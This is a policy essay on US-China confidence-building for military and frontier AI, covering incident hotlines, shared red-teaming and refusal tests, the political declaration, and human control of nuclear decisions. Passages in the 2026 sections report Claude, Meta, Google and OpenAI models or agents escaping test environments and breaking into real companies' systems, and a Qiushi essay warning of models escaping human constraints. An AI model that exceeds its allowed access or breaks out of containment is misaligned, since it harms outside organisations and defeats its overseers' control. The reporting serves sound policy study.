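In joint red teaming, outsiders attack a model to find its flaws, and in table-top exercises, officials talk through an imaginary crisis. Both show each side how the other would act in an emergency. The precedent is Locked Shields, a yearly cyber defence exercise that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. But NATO's cyber defence centre hosts it, so it mostly shows that friendly countries can practise together. According to the proceedings, even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low. Unofficial meetings between experts from competing countries are a more realistic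 start.

The last proposal is to share datasets and evaluations, especially collections of dangerous requests that a model should refuse and tests of whether it refuses them. This proposal has less to do with preventing rivals from misreading each other than the other measures do, although a common test would let developers in different countries mean the same thing by "safe". AI companies had already published some evaluation tools. American export rules restrict some of the most relevant weapons information, so many companies test their models only on material outside those rules. Refusals also protect only against dangers somebody has already identified.

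Participants suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring by giving them access to shared testing facilities, then to data and subsidies. Shoker and colleagues doubted that this would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

### Pakistan and the case for helping a rival

In the 2024 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Reddie gave a reason to share some safety tools with adversaries as well as friends. A rival that deploys an unstable AI system is more likely to have an accident that harms other countries. He described a scenario in which a rival calls the hotline to say that its system is misbehaving, but the system still hits an American ally. If the ally belonged to NATO, Washington would still have to decide whether the alliance's promise of collective defence applied, though a working hotline would help it decide.

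Reddie compared this with discussions in the 1990s about giving Pakistan nuclear technical assistance. The interviewer, James Lindsay, explained that once a country has nuclear weapons, other governments want them to be hard to steal or set off by accident, even if they have just spent years urging the country not to build any. Reddie concluded that militaries will use AI systems regardless, so developers should share whatever testing methods they can without revealing how their best models work. AI companies had told him they were "fairly certain" they could do this.

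Neither the interview nor the proceedings cites a test of that belief. Shoker and colleagues argue for it by treating performance and safety as separate lines of research. For example, they class a model's knowledge of nuclear physics as a capability and its refusal to give details about building a bomb as a safety feature. Companies publish safety tools while keeping other work secret, which is evidence that they believe in the distinction but not evidence that the distinction is correct.

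They are probably right about refusals. Suppose an American company gives a Chinese one a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen. If the Chinese company fixes the failures, its model will help dangerous users less and gain almost nothing in general ability. The main risk is that someone could learn from the questions what to ask. Shoker and colleagues thought this risk was low as long as the datasets contained only public information, but could rise if models began discovering new chemical or biological agents.

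Reliability is different because the same fix can make a system both safer and more militarily capable. For example, a test might show when a targeting system mistakes airliners for bombers. A rival that used the test to correct those mistakes would be less likely to shoot down civilians, but it would also have a better targeting system. Reddie himself argued that there are times when one wants an adversary's AI to "actually work fairly well".

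Some training methods also make models both safer and more useful. According to the proceedings, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made public models safer. It also made them much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people find them useful.

The Pakistan comparison contains a mild form of this problem. A lock that prevents unauthorised use may make a government more comfortable keeping a warhead ready, but it doesn't make the warhead more powerful. With AI, the overlap between safety and capability can be much larger, and China is a far closer competitor to the United States than Pakistan was. Reddie's case can still hold, since a somewhat better rival system may be worth accepting in return for fewer accidents, but governments would have to decide tool by tool what to share. Emergency procedures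 and tests of refusals reveal little, while tests of whether military systems behave reliably reveal more but are the most relevant to the accident Reddie described.

### What exists in 2026

Three years after the workshop, the United States and China have agreed to set up a version of its first proposal. In September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "SI", or super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement used the phrase "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

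As of 11 November, the channel was still being developed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents, but he gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. He also said the two countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Reddie had recommended a similar exchange in 2024.

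A system of notices avoids part of the problem in the balloon crisis, because a government can send a warning even if the other side refuses to talk. But it works only if the country that had the accident chooses to report it. If Cha is right that Chinese officials avoid giving their superiors bad news, they may find it even harder to send bad news abroad. American officials have a different problem, because a company would usually learn of an accident before they did. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan proposed an AI hotline with China and also called for the reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

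American companies had just shown that they would disclose some failures publicly. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wrote that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had been reckless and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

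These disclosures do some of what the workshop wanted from incident sharing. Reddie, Shoker and Walker described such sharing mainly as an exchange between companies, and any developer, including a Chinese one, could read Anthropic's account and check its own test systems for the same error. The cases also show gaps in the 2023 discussion. Shoker and colleagues left out cyber risks because other forums were already working on rules for cyberspace. They also suggested sorting incidents into dangerous new abilities and large-scale misuse, but a test that escapes onto the internet does not fit neatly into either group.

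Public disclosure does much less between states. Each company chose what to reveal and when, and no government took on a duty to report anything in return. If one of these models had entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company and needed to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. A public statement from the company might eventually explain the error, but it would not be an official American response or answer Beijing's questions during the crisis.

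China contributes even less to the exchange. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reports Bessent's claim that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this helped Beijing realise how powerful the technology was. Brown links the episode to a threat report by Anthropic. So the public learned of a Chinese model's failure from an American company and an American minister, whereas the planned channel would need Beijing to report such failures itself.

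## The political declaration on military AI and talks with China

In February 2023, the same year as the workshop, the United States alone issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By spring 2024 more than fifty countries had signed the voluntary agreement. In his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Reddie called the process "a little bit of a model" for how Washington should approach new technologies.

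The Pentagon already had principles for AI, which Reddie summarised as using it ethically, making sure it can be trusted, choosing suitable tasks for it, and avoiding serious failures. The State and Defense Departments turned these principles into a declaration of how the American military saw the use of AI in war, and the State Department then invited other countries to sign. An updated text came out in November 2023 with a first group of new signatories, including the UK, Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The signatories first met in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Reddie liked that the declaration had changed as other countries joined.

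Signatories accept that any use of AI in armed conflict must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. They also promise that their armed forces will adopt the declaration's principles for developing, deploying and using AI responsibly. But none of this is legally binding, as Rosen (2024) points out in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*.

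### Why it moved faster than the UN talks

States have debated a ban or a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with little progress. Reddie blames disagreements, even over what counts as AI, between China and Russia on one side and the United States and its partners on the other. The declaration avoided this problem because one government wrote the first draft and the others could sign it or stay out, so nobody could hold up the text by disputing a definition.

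The split at the UN was less clear-cut than Reddie suggests. Rosen notes that the United States, the UK and Russia have repeatedly said that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department and White House official Chris McGuire says the United States opposed bans on "killer robots" and offered its allies other frameworks because it will probably need fully autonomous weapons at some point. So the declaration moved quickly partly because it commits countries to much less than a ban would, and its speed is little evidence of whether it has changed how any army fights.

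### The countries that stayed out

China, Russia and Israel had not endorsed the declaration when Rosen wrote in August 2024, although the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were the main testing grounds for military AI. Most of the countries that signed were, in Reddie's words, "the likely parties that you'd expect". An agreement among like-minded countries may do nothing to restrain the countries they worry about.

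Rosen found that the promise has gaps even for its signatories. It covers "military organizations", so an intelligence agency such as the CIA could use AI to pick targets without falling under it. Outsiders also have almost no way to check whether a signatory is keeping its word. AI doesn't necessarily change how a weapon looks, and many weapons can operate with or without it. Investigators who examine the crater after an air strike can't tell from it whether a model chose the target.

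It is unclear whether the declaration restrains even the United States. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the American military as "moving aggressively" to put AI into service, and cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran. This doesn't break the declaration, which calls on states to use AI responsibly but lets them use a great deal of it. But it is hard to see what an American commander could do that would clearly break it.

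Reddie answers that the declaration made progress when the UN talks could not. That is a reasonable defence if the realistic alternative was no agreement, and Rosen agrees that a treaty or ban was unlikely. Rosen would extend the declaration to intelligence agencies, give signatories the technical tools to carry it out, and develop confidence-building measures with China and the Global South.

The day before the March 2024 meeting, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) proposed in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that the signatories exchange what they learn from red teaming and from evaluations, which are standardised tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Knowing that a rival has a general-purpose model tells a country little about the rival's plans, but test results would at least show how the model behaves, and they need not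 reveal how its developers built it.

The exchange could also help after an accident. If a country has disclosed a flaw in its system and that flaw later causes an incident, its claim that the system malfunctioned is more believable. This would work best for specific flaws, because a government that had announced that its drones "may misidentify targets" could use that as an excuse for almost any attack.

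Shoker and colleagues admitted that testers see only part of what a large model can do because they can't try every possible prompt. They also thought the American institute best placed to help had far too little money. A recent Senate proposal would have given it $10 million, while its British counterpart had received £100 million.

They hoped shared results would persuade countries to see the dangers the same way. But they proposed the exchange for the declaration's signatories, so it would mostly produce a shared view among partners. To persuade China, somebody would first have to bring it into a similar exchange. They did suggest that two rival countries could test models together privately, much as diplomats hold joint war games.

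The best evidence Shoker and colleagues give that voluntary contact can survive a crisis comes from Russia. Russia had stopped its notifications under New START, but they report that it kept sharing information about missile launches under a separate Cold War arrangement, even during the invasion of Ukraine.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

A narrower promise has made more progress with China. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a person involved "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who appears with McGuire in ChinaTalk. McGuire had suggested such a statement in 2021, and recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea strange because they could not see why anyone would let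 AI decide.

Few people want to keep AI out of nuclear systems altogether. Reddie says militaries already use it to look for patterns and anomalies in early-warning sensor data. He worries about the next step, in which software would combine data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources and send the result straight to the decision-maker. That would save time, but it would bypass the analysts who know the context and might notice that something is wrong. Officials might also get used to approving whatever the software recommends.

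Reddie also argues that there is no relevant training data for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Political scientists have datasets of past wars and disputes, but he would be "very uncomfortable" if leaders relied on them for this decision. He would not trust artificial data from simulations and war games either, although he runs war games himself. A model built in January 2022 to predict when military exercises lead to war, he says, would have learned from thousands of exercises that did not lead to war, so it would not have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence agencies did predict the invasion, partly because they saw that blood banks near the border were full.

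That example is strongest as an objection to a model based only on the statistics of past exercises. A modern language model could take a report about the blood banks into account. The more lasting problem is that nobody can measure how often such a model would be right about launching a nuclear weapon, because there are no real cases to compare its advice against.

Human leaders have no experience of nuclear war either, so the missing data is not evidence that they would decide better than software. In a war game Reddie's team ran for the State Department, one player said there was no guarantee that his own decision would be better than the software's, and Reddie agreed. He thinks people want a human to decide so that somebody can be held responsible. That is a reason for human control even if the software becomes very good.

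In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi describes their wording as much simpler and less expansive than the American promise of 2022. Both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which showed that they had the same stated intent. Vaddi counts this as a win in arms control with China, but he would not call it an agreement.

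The 2024 statement had no verification comparable to New START's warhead counts. To check it, inspectors would have to see how AI fits into each country's nuclear command system, which Vaddi calls "a well-kept secret". Even complete access might not settle the matter, because a human would still have made the decision even if software could assemble the evidence, recommend a strike and leave a president two minutes to approve it.

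Vaddi raises another difficult case, in which a president approves a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then carry out the individual attacks. McGuire thinks the first decision to use nuclear weapons must clearly be human, but expects commanders to delegate later decisions once a nuclear war has started. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on doesn't settle which decisions can be delegated.

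Both countries may keep the promise anyway, since leaders have good reasons not to hand such a decision to a machine. But the promise doesn't restrain them much if they would have acted the same way without it. It would be harder to keep for a country that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union is supposed to have built a system for this situation in the 1980s, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", that could launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. Reddie says Russia has reportedly revised the system and uses it in some form. Specialists dispute whether it ever left humans out entirely. Russia was not part of the 2024 statement.

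### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since

In November 2023, Biden and Xi had first agreed to hold government talks on AI. Shortly before the first round, expected in May 2024, Reddie said he hoped officials would identify uses of AI that both sides considered unacceptable, share ways of testing models, and discuss how each military was adopting foundation models. The nuclear statement six months later was a small step towards identifying unacceptable uses.

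Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the round planned for that month would be the first of Trump's presidency. So the contact Reddie had welcomed in 2024 led to no formal AI talks for more than a year and a half after Trump took office.

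The Beijing summit also showed that the two governments can agree on a term without agreeing on its meaning. Both presented the outcome as "strategic stability", an arms control term that the White House used for a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by it.

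The September summit in Washington produced the planned channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the nuclear statement.

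Those are two different promises. If the rule requires a human to take part in every military decision, the automated missile defences already in service would break it. If it covers only "major" actions, somebody has to define "major". Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence, whereas the details of the 2026 pledge come from American officials.

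Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries have continued to compete during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

### Signs of political will

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automating AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signatures later passed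 1,300.

The letter says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Reddie's account of why governments accept limits on nuclear weapons starts from a similar problem.

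Having such senior signatories matters because their companies hold much of the knowledge any agreement would need. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later and did not promise to do so. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a more concrete sign when he said the company had paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. That pause followed an accident at OpenAI, though, so it is weak evidence that any company would stop while its rivals kept going.

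The think tank IFP took up the letter's request and tried to make it more precise. It proposed setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crossed one to move computing power and staff to safety work or new applications. It also wanted American officials to use the talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. In the same recommendations, IFP called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Doing both could make sense, since a lead might give Washington time and leverage, but tighter controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to agree to joint guidelines.

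Some of the difficulty shows in an essay that Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. On military AI, Qing Yuan wrote that faster command systems could turn a software error into a rapidly escalating conflict, and that existing international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons.

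According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that the subject is now acceptable to discuss at a high level of the Party. But it may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing AI down.

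Qing Yuan also complained that the UN was struggling to coordinate AI governance and that countries still drew different red lines for autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan blamed unnamed countries for imposing export controls and for bypassing the UN to form small clubs, and said the resulting distrust had made it hard to advance cooperation on military AI. The essay did not mention the political declaration, but Washington drafted the declaration and then opened it mainly to its partners, which is close to what Qing Yuan was objecting to. Drafting it that way kept the declaration out of the UN's disputes, but probably also made it harder for China to sign.

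Eleven days later, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance") recommended that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust. It proposed a "long-term dialogue" on limiting autonomous weapons. American officials, by contrast, were already presenting human control of military AI as one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen meeting.
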